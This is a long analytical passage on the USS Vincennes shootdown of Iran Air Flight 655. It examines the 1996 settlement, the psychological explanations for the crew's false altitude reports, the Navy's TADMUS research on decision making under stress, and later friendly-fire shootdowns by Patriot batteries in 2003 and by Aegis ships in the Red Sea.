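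The judges never ruled on any of this. In August 1994 the two governments asked the court to postpone its hearings because they were negotiating, according to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016). They signed an agreement on 9 February 1996, and the court closed the case on 22 February.

Under the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States agreed to pay $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims. The remaining $70 million settled unrelated claims between the two countries. In it, the United States recognised the shootdown as "a terrible human tragedy" and expressed deep regret for the deaths, but did not admit liability. Iran gave up all further claims over the case, and both governments agreed that the settlement would set no legal precedent.

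The payment to the Iranian families averaged about $249,000 for each victim. In 1989 the United States had offered voluntary payments of $250,000 for each victim who earned a wage and $100,000 for each who did not. Iran forbade its citizens to accept while the case was pending. Some relatives of the other 42 victims accepted payment much earlier, and 32 of them had received a total of $1.84 million by March 1991.

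Because Iran and the United States settled, no court tested Rogers's account of the boats, determined when he entered Iranian waters or ruled on whether he had a right to be there.

### How choosing the fight affected the crew

Evans complained that Fogarty and his reviewers had focused on the pressure of the last five minutes and ignored the actions that created it. Rogers had 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. Evans thought Rogers could have gained time by approaching the boats more slowly.

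Staying farther south would not have gained Rogers much time by itself. According to the positions in the American pleading, the Vincennes fired its missiles about five nautical miles from where it had been at 06:10, and Flight 655 covered that distance in under a minute. The gun battle was a bigger problem because it divided his attention, and he was still fighting the boats as the aircraft approached. He had been under less time pressure when the battle began. Rogers said on television in 1992 that "Time is a demon here", but later that month he told a Navy newspaper that asking permission to fire, which had taken two minutes to obtain, was a good idea "if you have the time".

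The battle also made a contact from Bandar Abbas look more threatening. ICAO's experts accepted that Rogers could not rule out Iranian air support for the boats, since Iranian fighters had joined the fighting in April. Without the battle, there would have been nothing for aircraft to support. In the previous month, American ships had routinely challenged Iranian military aircraft by radio without shooting any down.

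A captain who chooses a fight helps determine how much time his crew will have to assess an unexpected aircraft and what they will expect it to be. Time pressure and expectation may still have caused the error, but on this view they resulted partly from Rogers's decisions and from Less's decision to let him fire. The argument explains the false altitude reports less well, because the gunfire did not change the figures on the tactical information coordinator's read-out, which showed an aircraft climbing.

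## Did the crew see what it expected to see?

The tactical information coordinator (TIC) had the correct altitude on the read-out in front of him when he began reporting that Flight 655 was descending. Fogarty's medical advisers suggested that the cause was scenario fulfillment, meaning that the TIC was so sure of an attack that he no longer took in figures that contradicted it.

### One operator's certainty

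The TIC had no doubt that an Iranian F-14 was heading for the ship and ignoring its warnings. According to the medical opinion Crist quoted, "the mind may reject incongruent data" in that state. Fogarty traced the TIC's conviction to the single Mode II reply, which probably came from another aircraft. Once the identification supervisor (IDS) had announced it, he and the TIC both believed the aircraft was an F-14, and Fogarty thought the TIC then unintentionally distorted the information he passed on.

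The medical team also blamed fatigue, stress and tension, but a tired or frightened operator might misread an altitude in either direction, while one who expects an attack should tend to read the aircraft as lower and faster than it is. Most of the crew's errors made Flight 655 look more dangerous, which suggests that expectation explains them better. This evidence is weaker than the number of errors implies, because the operators were listening to one another and could have repeated a single mistake several times.

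GW gave more direct evidence. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, he admitted that his judgment had been influenced by the holiday warning, the F-14s' move to Bandar Abbas, the Iranian P-3 to the west, the gun battle, and an earlier sighting of an Iranian F-14 that sent the same Mode II code, 1100. Apart from the code, none of this came from watching Flight 655.

### The psychologists' testimony

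On 6 October 1988, five psychologists chosen through the American Psychological Association testified to the House Armed Services Committee. Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, reports that they spent much of their time discussing how people make decisions under stress and the failure of the Office of Naval Research and other agencies to fund enough research on it.

Richard Nisbett of the University of Michigan told Congress that the captain and crew had suffered from "expectancy bias", according to *The psychology of USS Vincennes incident* (2014). This bias occurs when expecting something to happen distorts how people perceive events. His explanation covered far more people than the Navy's medical opinion, which dealt mainly with the TIC.

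Expectation explains Rogers's actions less well. He had the April fighting in mind and did little with the suggestion that the aircraft was commercial. But he also refused to fire at 20 miles because one sign of an F-14, its radar signal, was missing, which suggests he did not see only what he expected. He also did not misread the altitude, because he was relying on GW for it.

The panel also objected to blaming "operator error". One of the psychologists spoke of a "glass cockpit" syndrome, which Rochlin describes as a property of large, sophisticated systems that people operate under high stress and with high stakes. Rochlin complained that neither the committee nor the Navy followed this up.

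Rochlin thought that stress explained little. He held that designers should assume a warship's crew will be under stress in battle, and he saw no evidence that the Vincennes crew was under more stress than the crew of any ship fighting in unfamiliar waters. In his view, the crew had no time to try out other explanations and reacted "within the script they were already playing". His explanation is close to the Navy's idea of scenario fulfillment, but he blamed the way the Navy had equipped and trained the whole team rather than one sailor's state of mind.

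### Whom the officers believed

The TIC was a petty officer, so his belief could lead to a missile launch only if more senior people accepted it. Fogarty concluded that the TIC saw the anti-air warfare coordinator (AAWC) as an inexperienced and weak leader and began to lead in his place. The others accepted the TIC's reports. GW had worked with these operators and trusted them more than the figures on his own screen, and Rogers had the same confidence in GW. So when the TIC called out a number over a crowded voice net, Rogers took it as the considered view of his best air-defence officer.

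The reports also seemed to confirm one another. Crowe noted that three other people on watch supported the TIC's belief that the aircraft was descending, but he could not tell whether they had reached that belief independently. At least one witness, a radar operator whose console had no altitude read-out, had not. He remembered hearing that the aircraft had dropped by 5,000 or 6,000 feet.

The IFF codes show the same problem. An air controller said he saw Mode II code 1100 and Mode III code 6675 on his character read-out, the same two codes the IDS reported. The ship's computers held neither code for that track. The IDS was using a separate unit and could have picked up both codes from another aircraft, but the controller could not have read them where he said he did. The controller also said he wrote them on his console shortly before the missiles hit, so he may have copied down what he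 heard.

Someone has to notice when several reports come from one source. Rochlin's research group had watched crews train on American aircraft carriers, where the tactical action officer combines information from separate teams and judges the threat. On the Vincennes, that officer was busy with the boats, and GW, who was responsible for the air picture, was also working the radio. Nobody took responsibility for checking the suggestion that the aircraft was commercial.

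This explains how a false report could survive long enough to influence the captain. It doesn't explain why the TIC made it.

### Remembering a descent

Several witnesses gave the investigators altitudes that together describe a descending aircraft.

| Witness | Distance from the ship | Altitude he remembered | Altitude on the tapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GW | 38 to 40 miles | 9,800 feet | About 4,000 to 5,000 feet |
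| Air tracker | 25 miles | 12,000 feet | 8,400 feet |
| Combat systems coordinator | 22 miles | 10,300 feet | 9,200 feet |
| Air controller | 15 miles | 7,700 feet | 11,000 feet |
| Air tracker | 10 miles | 7,800 feet | 12,950 feet |

The early figures are too high and the late ones too low. Some may be real readings that the men later attached to the wrong moment.

Four witnesses remembered a height of 7,800 feet at various points in the last minute or so before the missiles hit. The air tracker said of the figure, "I haven't been able to get out of my mind". Flight 655 passed through that height twice, first while climbing about 27 miles from the ship, more than two minutes before the launch, and then while falling, about half a minute after the first missile struck. Fogarty attributed one of the four memories to the plane's fall, and another witness recalled hearing the figure after the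 shot.

The witnesses also had time to learn the number from one another. The Vincennes reported an altitude of 7,800 feet in its official message on the evening of the shootdown, and Crowe's first public account had the aircraft descending at 7,500 feet, according to Time. Fogarty's team began its interviews three days later. By then, a crewman could have sincerely remembered 7,800 feet without having seen it on his screen before the launch.

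Taken with the tapes, the TIC's own testimony suggests that he first reported a descent after Rogers had turned the key. He said that the altitude did not change between 15 and 11 miles, and that he reported it falling at 11 miles, possibly at 10, and at 9. The tapes show the aircraft at 12 miles at 06:54:00 and at 10 miles at 06:54:22, when the first missile left. It would therefore have passed 11 miles at about 06:54:11, six seconds after Rogers turned the key.

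Taken literally, this means the false reports came too late to affect the decision. But Rogers listed the falling altitude among his reasons for firing, and GW remembered hearing about it continuously. The TIC was also wrong by about a mile when he said the missiles left with the aircraft at 9 miles, so he more likely misjudged the ranges. Still, the investigators' estimate that Rogers heard of a descent for 20 to 30 seconds is less certain than the times they took directly from the tapes.

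These memories are good evidence that the crew came to believe the plane was descending, but weaker evidence that expectation altered what anyone saw at the time, since much of the distortion may have happened afterward. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, a paper on the shootdown, uses such discrepancies to argue that investigators should change how they reconstruct events.

### The view from the Sides

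The frigate USS Sides tracked the same aircraft from about 18 miles away. One of its operators read an altitude of 7,000 feet and a Mode III code of 6707, and decided it was a "Haj" flight, the crews' name for the regular service from Bandar Abbas. A second man remembered the same assessment. An observer described growing excitement and yelling in the combat information center about a commercial aircraft.

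The ship's captain, Commander Carlson, noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, judged the aircraft no threat and turned his attention to the Iranian P-3. He gave four reasons: how close the aircraft would come to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of any radar signal, and precedent.

Rochlin emphasized this contrast. He wrote that the Sides had accepted the aircraft as an airliner "in precisely the same circumstances", and that a simpler ship had succeeded where an advanced one failed. The first claim is true of two men in the crew, but nothing in Fogarty's findings shows that Carlson had identified an airliner. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's case study, he realized what the aircraft was only as the wreckage came down. His reasons for dismissing the threat would have applied to an F-14 as well, so he could dismiss it without deciding that the aircraft was something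 else.

The two ships were also in quite different circumstances. The Sides was not fighting gunboats, and the aircraft was closing on the Vincennes but would cross the Sides's path at a distance. The Sides's crew had heard about an F-14 by radio but had not seen a Mode II reply. Nobody on Carlson's team was shouting that the aircraft was diving, and the Vincennes was coordinating air defence for the group. A comparison of only two ships cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

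The comparison shows that a crew with ordinary equipment could see a climbing aircraft with a civil-looking code, even after hearing it called an F-14. It also shows that a correct assessment can easily get lost. The two men who thought the aircraft was a Haj flight said they had told the tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it.

Men on the Sides also misremembered the aircraft's altitude and speed. Their tactical action officer recalled it leaving Bandar Abbas at about 10,000 feet and 400 knots, but the Vincennes's tapes recorded 2,500 feet and 232 knots. Another man remembered 480 knots. Neither man was in a gun battle, so a wrong number in a witness's statement does not by itself indicate combat stress or a fixed belief in an attack.

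### The odds of a fighter

Expecting a fighter may have been reasonable. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how much weight an expectation deserves. It multiplies the odds, before any evidence, that the aircraft was a fighter by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the aircraft were a fighter than if it were an airliner.

The airline timetable listed ten civil flights from Bandar Abbas on 3 July, and F-14s had been flying one patrol a day from there. Before any other evidence, the odds that a departing aircraft was an F-14 were therefore 1 to 10, or a 9 percent chance. To be 90 percent sure it was an F-14, the crew would have needed evidence 90 times as probable with an F-14 as with an airliner, and to be 99 percent sure, 990 times as probable.

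But these odds don't account for the time of day. The ten entries have only six different departure times, and Flight 655 was the only flight due before 12:40 local time. Six of the previous eight F-14 patrols were in the morning, and three of the last four began at 10:30. Flight 655 took off at 10:17, 27 minutes after its scheduled time and 13 minutes before the time those three patrols began. If we count only mornings, the odds are 0.75 patrols to one airliner, or a 43 percent chance of an F-14. The evidence then has to be only 12 times as probable with an F-14 as with an airliner to make the crew 90 percent sure.

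The report has no figures for the strength of the other evidence, so the ratios below are assumptions. Suppose a gun battle made an F-14 flight four times as likely, and an F-14 would send the Mode II code half the time. A crew that trusted its equipment might put the chance of seeing that code by mistake at 1 in 50, for a ratio of 25. If the crew knew the reply could have come from another aircraft at the same airfield, it might raise that chance to 1 in 5, which would lower the ratio to 2.5.

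| Evidence, added in turn | Chance of an F-14 if the crew trusts the Mode II reply | Chance if the crew doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| Morning take-off | 43% | 43% |
| Gun battle | 75% | 75% |
| Mode II reply | 99% | 88% |
| Then a steady climb, 10 times more probable with an airliner | 88% | 43% |
| Or a descent, 25 times more probable with an F-14 | Over 99.9% | 99.5% |

On these assumptions, the battle made a fighter a better guess than an airliner before anyone saw a code, and the false reply made a fighter almost certain. Correct altitude reports would have restored real doubt only in a crew that was already wary of the reply. This partly supports Crowe's view that the altitude error did not decide the outcome. But a false report of descent still strengthens the case for a fighter considerably, because it replaces the best remaining evidence for an airliner with evidence for an attack.

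The calculation also assumes that each piece of evidence is counted only once. If GW heard the IDS, the AAWC and an air controller all mention Mode II and treated their reports as three confirmations, he would have been far more confident than one momentary reply justified.

Recent experience could also have misled the crew. Of the 150 radio challenges that American ships had issued in the previous month, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Anyone judging by those challenges would have put the odds of a military aircraft rather than an airliner at more than 60 to 1. But ships mostly challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, so the figures were a poor guide to what an unidentified aircraft leaving a shared airport was likely to be.

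The same record should have been more reassuring about the aircraft's intentions. The last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship had been in February, so none of the 125 challenges had ended in one. A common statistical rule therefore puts the true rate of attack below about 3 in 125, or 2.4 percent. The gun battle made an attack more likely than that, as the fighting in April had shown. Even so, proof that the aircraft was an F-14 would not have shown that it was about to attack.

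### Klein's objection

Some psychologists reject the idea that bias explains such errors. Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, described how experienced people decide quickly by recognising a situation as typical of ones they know. In another chapter of the same book, Marvin Cohen challenged the usual claims about decision bias and questioned how researchers can tell that a decision was an error. In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein applied this outlook to the Vincennes, arguing that the crew had reasoned soundly from bad data and that "bias" was a label applied in hindsight.

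Klein has a good case on the identification. If track 4131 had been an F-14, the same reasoning from the airfield, the battle and the Mode II code would have looked skilled. A sound decision can turn out badly, so the deaths of 290 people do not show that the crew reasoned poorly. Klein's argument also applies to Rogers, who was relying on what GW told him.

The altitude reports are harder to defend in this way. An operator who reports a descent while his read-out shows a climb is wrong whatever the aircraft turns out to be, and we can judge that without hindsight. Fogarty suggested an innocent explanation, that the TIC had mixed up range and altitude, but that would still be a misreading of good data. GW's case falls in between, because he received a bad report but had the means to check it.

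Klein's argument could still apply to the TIC if the TIC's read-out was showing a different aircraft. Dotterway found support for Rogers's claim that another aircraft had appeared under Flight 655's first track number, 4474, and concluded that the main cause was a failure to tell the two aircraft apart. HMS Manchester had used 4474 at 06:51 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. Anyone on the Vincennes who entered 4474 after that would have seen the strike aircraft's data instead of Flight 655's.

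The tapes offer some support for this. During 06:52 one operator selected track 4474 for five seconds, when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The IDS later remembered Flight 655 flying at 445 knots, and another operator remembered 450, although the airliner never went much above 380. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up over the number 4131, but somebody may still have looked up 4474.

The second aircraft may explain the speed that people remembered, but it does not explain the altitude reports. The system dropped track 4474 no later than 06:53:45, forty seconds after the operator selected it. Fogarty estimated that the TIC's reports were accurate until about then. The track was already gone from the ship's computers when the TIC began to report a descent.

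## The Navy's research and redesign after 1988

Around 1990 the Navy began funding research on decisions under stress, which the psychologists had told Congress was lacking. The programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), ran through the decade. According to *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996), it was prompted by both the attack on the Stark and the loss of Flight 655. The Stark had held fire against a real threat and the Vincennes had fired at a harmless aircraft, so simply making crews quicker or slower to shoot would have reduced one danger and increased the other.

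Earlier Navy programmes had tried to give commanders more time by processing and displaying data faster, as Green (1994) explains in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*. TADMUS studied how officers used the data. Researchers in San Diego designed displays for the captain and the tactical action officer (TAO), and a group in Orlando developed training for the whole air-defence team.

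### Ambiguous aircraft in a simulator

Both groups used a simulator in which networked personal computers represented six stations in an Aegis combat information center. Players could act as the captain, the TAO, the anti-air warfare coordinator, the tactical information coordinator (TIC), the identification supervisor (IDS) or an electronic warfare supervisor, who identifies radar signals. The simulator had no station for GW, the adviser whose reports Rogers had relied on.

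The scenarios were set near a coast, often in the Persian Gulf, with many aircraft that might or might not be dangerous. Hutchins and colleagues explain that crews generally consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet harmless and one below 10,000 feet a possible threat. Between those altitudes, where Flight 655 was when the first missile hit it, altitude alone is weak evidence either way. Whether an aircraft is climbing or descending can be more informative than its altitude at one moment.

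In an early experiment, six pairs of officers, each playing a captain and a TAO, worked through four scenarios with simulated versions of the displays then in service. Each scenario lasted about 25 minutes and included 11 to 14 contacts that needed attention. Analysts found an average of 14 errors, apparently per scenario, that could lead to deaths or serious political embarrassment. The officers took only half the actions that their rules of engagement required.

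The researchers had deliberately made the scenarios overwhelming, so these figures do not describe an ordinary watch at sea. Most of the errors were omissions, such as failing to warn an aircraft or prepare the ship's defences. Only two were wrongful firings, both at Mirage F-1 fighters. In those cases, the analysts faulted the officers for skipping steps, not necessarily for deciding to shoot.

The officers' memory lapses were closer to what happened in 1988. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, reported that officers in these tests remembered climbing aircraft as descending, or the reverse, and confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033. Some also kept their first judgment of a contact whatever they learned later. Experienced officers could therefore get the direction of an altitude change wrong even when they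 were not under fire. This makes the TIC's error less puzzling, although he had the current altitude on his read-out and did not have to rely on memory alone.

### What the prototype display showed

Before designing anything, the San Diego group drew on an analysis of 14 real incidents involving Aegis crews. The incidents involved 183 decisions, 103 about what was happening and 80 about what to do. Officers made about 87 percent of the judgments about what was happening by matching a contact's features to something they had seen before. They compared several courses of action in only about 5 percent of the decisions about what to do.

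These findings fitted Klein's account of how experts decide, so the designers tried to help officers recognise a situation quickly. But the Vincennes crew had misread their situation, mistaking the airliner for a fighter coming to support the boats. When evidence conflicted, officers tended to work out a story that would explain it. The designers added another display for these cases, based on research into how jurors do the same, and expected it to make officers less likely to cling to a first impression.

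For quick recognition, the prototype drew the selected aircraft's path from the side, with altitude plotted against distance from the ship. The later version replayed the path every time an officer selected the track. The drawing also marked the range of the aircraft's weapons and the ship's own missiles. A later version of the text read-out added an arrow showing whether altitude was rising, level or falling, much like the marker Crowe had asked for in 1988. The side view would have shown Flight 655's path sloping upward from the runway to the point of impact, so nobody would have had to compare altitudes from memory to tell that it was climbing.

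The same module showed speed, so an officer could also check a report that an aircraft was accelerating. This would have been less useful for Flight 655, because the airliner did speed up for most of its climb.

The basis for assessment display, which was for questioning an identification, listed the evidence for and against a contact being a threat and the assumptions an officer had to make to conclude that it was one. In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison explain that people tend to form a few hypotheses from early data and find it hard to add more, even when later data contradict the first ones. An officer could call up the case for "non-threat" in the same format and compare the two cases.

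For track 4131, the evidence for a threat might have included its departure from a partly military airfield, its closing course and its radio silence. The steady climb and the lack of any fighter's radar signal would have been evidence against a threat. The officer would also have had to assume that the aircraft carried a weapon it could use against a ship. Writing that assumption down was meant to prompt him to seek a way to test it, for instance by sending a friendly aircraft to look at the contact.

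The IDS had announced the false Mode II reply by voice, so the prototype would not have removed it. But the prototype's display also showed the IFF data attached to the track, which in this case was only Mode III. An officer who noticed that this did not match the announcement might have asked for another check.

The side view would not have helped a captain who had selected a gunboat, as Crist believed Rogers had. The designers addressed this with a list of the most urgent tracks and the latest alert for each. In the later version, a row of small read-outs always showed the altitude, speed and identity of those tracks, without anyone having to select them.

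Officers who tried early versions wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire, so the designers left the decision to them. One module did prompt them to act, by drawing each required step as a bar along a distance scale. The bar showed the earliest and latest points at which warning an aircraft or readying a defence would be useful. This would help a crew that was forgetting to defend its ship. But if the crew had already mistaken an airliner for a fighter, the module might only have moved them more smoothly toward firing.

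### Eight teams with and without the display

Morrison and colleagues tested an earlier version of the prototype with eight teams of experienced officers, focusing on each team's captain and TAO. Every team played two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added, for 32 runs in all. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour either condition. During each scenario they asked the officers which contacts mattered most, and compared their answers with those of five independent experts.

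| Measure | Effect of adding the prototype |
|---|---|
| Important contacts identified | More at the early and middle checks, no difference late in the scenario |
| Defensive actions against imminent threats | Teams more often took them on time |
| Warnings and fire-control radar illuminations | No difference |
| Messages about sensor data | Fewer per minute |
| Usefulness, rated by the officers | 5.97 out of 7 |
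| Ease of use, rated by the officers | 4.16 out of 5 |

The most encouraging result is that crews identified important contacts earlier, which gives them more time to investigate. Crews also communicated more efficiently. About a fifth of all messages were clarifications, and a smaller share of these concerned altitude, speed, identity or IFF when crews used the prototype. However, the paper's abstract overstates the result by reporting significantly fewer clarifying messages, since the detailed results show no difference in their total number between the two conditions.

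The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the published test for messages about sensor data seems to count 16 independent comparisons from only eight teams, and results from the same team tend to be similar. The researchers could not separate the effects of the individual modules. Officers looked most often at the upper half of the screen, which held the side view and the prompts to act. They rated the basis for assessment highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, but they used it less.

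That rating was an opinion, and the experiment's reported results did not include how often teams wrongly fired at neutral aircraft. Teams scored higher on its clearest measure of performance when they defended themselves promptly. Prompt defense would have mattered more on the Stark than on the Vincennes, and a team could raise its score without becoming less likely to fire on an airliner.

With 16 runs using the prototype and 16 without it, the experiment was too small to measure such a rare mistake anyway. Suppose crews with ordinary displays wrongly shot down an airliner in one scenario out of 100, and the prototype halved that rate. An 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard would have required about 4,700 runs with the prototype and as many without it.

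### Training a team to share information

The Orlando group began by studying the mistakes crews made in training. Observers watched two teams of about 30 people prepare to join new ships and recorded 75 distinct problems over ten exercises. Of these, 44 percent were communication failures and 27 percent were failures to predict or explain what a teammate was doing. In nine cases nobody followed up a message as the team expected, much as nobody on the Vincennes pursued the call of "possible COMAIR".

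Janis Cannon-Bowers, who helped lead TADMUS, and her colleague Eduardo Salas thought such failures came from poor mental models of the team, meaning a member's understanding of what the others do and what they need to know. *Enhancing Team Performance in Tactical Environments*, by Duncan, Burns and colleagues including Cannon-Bowers, reports a test of a computer trainer for building that understanding. A sailor learning the IDS's job, for example, followed a scenario on screen, heard recorded teammates talking, and had to anticipate what to tell whom. He could replay the events he had found difficult.

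Four Navy teams formed for the experiment played a 30-minute scenario, spent three hours with the trainer and then played a similar scenario. A questionnaire tested how well they knew who should receive which information, and observers scored their teamwork and results.

| Measure | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, out of 96 | 58.2 | 67.4 |
| Teamwork | 58.0 | 62.8 |
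| Results in the scenario | 10.0 | 13.8 |

Only the questionnaire scores improved by more than chance could easily explain. Duncan and colleagues also reported a significant gain in teamwork, by a looser standard than usual, but not in results. They probably swapped the two labels, because recalculating from the four teams' scores gives their published test statistic, 2.61, for results and only about 1.43 for teamwork. Neither figure meets the conventional standard. The study also had no untrained teams for comparison, so practice in the first scenario might account for some of the improvement.

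The researchers compared the trained teams' messages with those of four untrained teams from a later study. The trained teams' total fell from 581 messages to 425, and the untrained teams' total fell from 367 to 302. If the trained teams had learned to pass on information without being asked, their total should have fallen more, as it did. But they also sent far more messages before the training began, so they had more room to cut back. The paper suggests that training encouraged discussion, but training cannot explain a difference that existed before it began.

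A larger experiment taught teams to notice signs of stress, help overloaded colleagues and anticipate what others needed. In some teams, the TAO also summarised the situation every three minutes, so that the others had to speak up only when their information differed from his. Serfaty (1996), in *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training*, reported that the training improved performance across sixty officers, especially under high stress. Green analysed the six teams at Monterey, two with no special training, two with the training, and two with both the training and the summaries. He also found that training helped, but he could not show that the level of stress made a difference, which he had little chance of detecting with only two teams in each group.

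The summaries help with the problem of 1988 only if people feel free to contradict them. The Vincennes team already shared a mental model in which track 4131 was an F-14. A TAO who repeated that every three minutes could have made the mistake harder to correct. If he had asked for contrary evidence each time, somebody might have read out the altitude.

Raters used versions of the same index to score tactical performance in the display test and in both training experiments. Johnston, Paris and Smith wrote in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (1999) that getting raters to agree had been a major challenge. They redesigned the index and retrained the raters for the programme's last experiment, which was to compare eight teams given both the display and the training with eight given neither.

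### What reached the ships

Training moved from the laboratory toward the fleet more easily than the display did, because it could run on ordinary computers or in a classroom and ships increasingly needed it. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris write that smaller budgets, smaller crews and more overseas operations in the 1990s shifted attention to teaching sailors aboard ship. They developed a self-paced trainer from the TADMUS findings.

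Because time was still limited, Johnston and colleagues cut the TADMUS training from an estimated twelve and a half hours to five and a half for their experiment. The parts they kept included team dimensional training, which a separate Navy programme had refined to support instructors aboard ship. Instructors note examples of how well a team exchanges information, communicates clearly, supports its members and takes initiative. The team then discusses its own performance under those headings, instead of going through events in order as in a normal debrief.

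This method has some of the better evidence behind it. *Guided team self-correction* (2008) reports two studies of Navy command and control teams. In the first, with 25 teams, those that used the method understood teamwork more accurately than those that had their usual debriefs. In the second, with 13 teams, those that used the method worked together better and achieved better results. Both studies had larger samples than the earlier experiments, but they still measured performance in training. The method also depends on regular practice and good instructors, and the Navy was still finding training failures aboard a cruiser in 2025.

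The prototype display was harder to bring into service because it needed live data from the ship's own systems. In 1996 Morrison and colleagues listed better integration with those systems as future work. Three years later, the prototype and the simulator still ran side by side without exchanging data, and role players had to smooth over any differences between what the two showed. In *Air Threat Assessment*, which drew on Navy studies from 1999 and 2000, Liebhaber and Feher were still proposing guidelines for a display to help officers judge threats.

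In 1996, eight years after Crowe suggested the simplest improvement, a marker showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, Hutchins and colleagues wrote that operational systems still required an officer to remember an aircraft's earlier altitude and subtract it from the current one. Aegis consoles may have gained such a marker later, but the TADMUS papers describe it only as part of the prototype.

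There is less public evidence on IFF. The TADMUS experiments tested neither the moving range gate that Fogarty had asked for nor a lesson on how the old gate could pick up a reply from the wrong aircraft. The Orlando trainer taught an IDS whom to tell about an identification. That is a different skill from checking whether the IFF reply came from the tracked aircraft, so an operator could do well in the training and still report another aircraft's Mode II code.

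## Later shootdowns by air-defence crews: Patriot in 2003, USS Gettysburg in 2024

An operator on the Vincennes saw a military IFF reply that the airliner had never sent. A US Army missile battery in 2003 and the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg in 2024 fired on friendly military aircraft that IFF had failed to identify as friendly.

### A British Tornado over Kuwait

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army used its Patriot batteries to stop ballistic missiles. The batteries had no general air-defence role, but they could protect themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home on a radar's transmissions.

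At 23:48 GMT on 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew saw a track marked as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They interrogated the track by IFF, got no answer and launched. Their missile hit the second Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both men aboard.

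The symbol on the screen came from a preset rule. The criteria in the Patriot computer were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. Nothing in its findings suggests that the radar mismeasured the aircraft's flight. In Aegis terms, this was a bad doctrine statement applied to a good track. The Vincennes also had a good track, but people made the error in that case.

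The IFF check should have caught the mistake. The Tornado's encrypted Mode IV reply had passed a ground test, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during its mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Aircrews had a procedure for returning without IFF, but they could follow it only if they knew their IFF had failed. The Patriot crew had also not loaded the codes for Mode I, an unencrypted reply that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although a power failure might have disabled Mode I as well.

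The crew had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew had practised recognising generic threats more than spotting false alarms. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) describes a briefing in which the Army blamed twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles, during which officers had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

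As on the Vincennes, a person approved this launch. The Vincennes's officers would have done better to trust the altitude on their read-outs, whereas the Patriot crew needed to doubt the symbol on their display. The Patriot crew had little basis for doubt because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

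### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

In a separate incident in April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies the pilot who was killed as Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reviewed both shootdowns and reported that Patriot had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. It also examined a third case, in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery that he believed was an enemy missile site.

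The board still called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 percent of Patriot's engagements, which matches two aircraft out of eleven targets. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so friendly fire from Patriot hit about one flight in 20,000.

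A classification rule has to be very accurate when almost everything in the sky is friendly. On these figures, a rule that mistook one flight in 1,000 for a missile would have produced 41 false missiles alongside the nine real ones. For most of its alarms to be correct, the rule could have mislabelled no more than about one flight in 4,600.

The board wrote that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", which suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training. The crew that shot down the Tornado already had the final say, so more control would have helped them only if they also had better information. The board recognised this problem too, describing a Patriot battery as often "very much alone" on the battlefield and finding that the American air-defence systems, including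 Aegis, were a long way from sharing one reliable picture of the sky. It was also puzzled that nobody had fixed Mode IV, which had performed badly in many exercises before the war.

### Aegis under fire in the Red Sea

The Houthis in Yemen launched the kind of attacks that Aegis crews had trained for. On 19 October 2023 the destroyer USS Carney shot down three land-attack cruise missiles, and over the next two years more than 30 American surface warships fought off Houthi missiles and drones.

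The closest call publicly known came on 30 January 2024, when an anti-ship missile came within a nautical mile of a US destroyer. In *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, Ziezulewicz (2024) reported that the ship stopped it with its Phalanx, a 20-millimetre gun that fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute. A missile flying at 600 knots covers the last nautical mile in six seconds, which leaves an officer no time to reconsider. A defence official would not say why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile first. The crew may have detected it late, hesitated, or fired and missed.

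Weather can also shorten the time available. Filipoff's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* cites 20 live-fire exercises in which the range at which the Aegis radar established a track varied by a factor of three to four, depending on conditions. A crew that first detects a 600-knot missile at 5 nautical miles has 30 seconds before impact. Galluch's sailors could have needed about that long just to launch in Semi-Auto. The Navy had mostly tested its radars off Virginia and southern California, and it revised its radar and weapons doctrine after missile attacks on its ships in the Red Sea in 2016.

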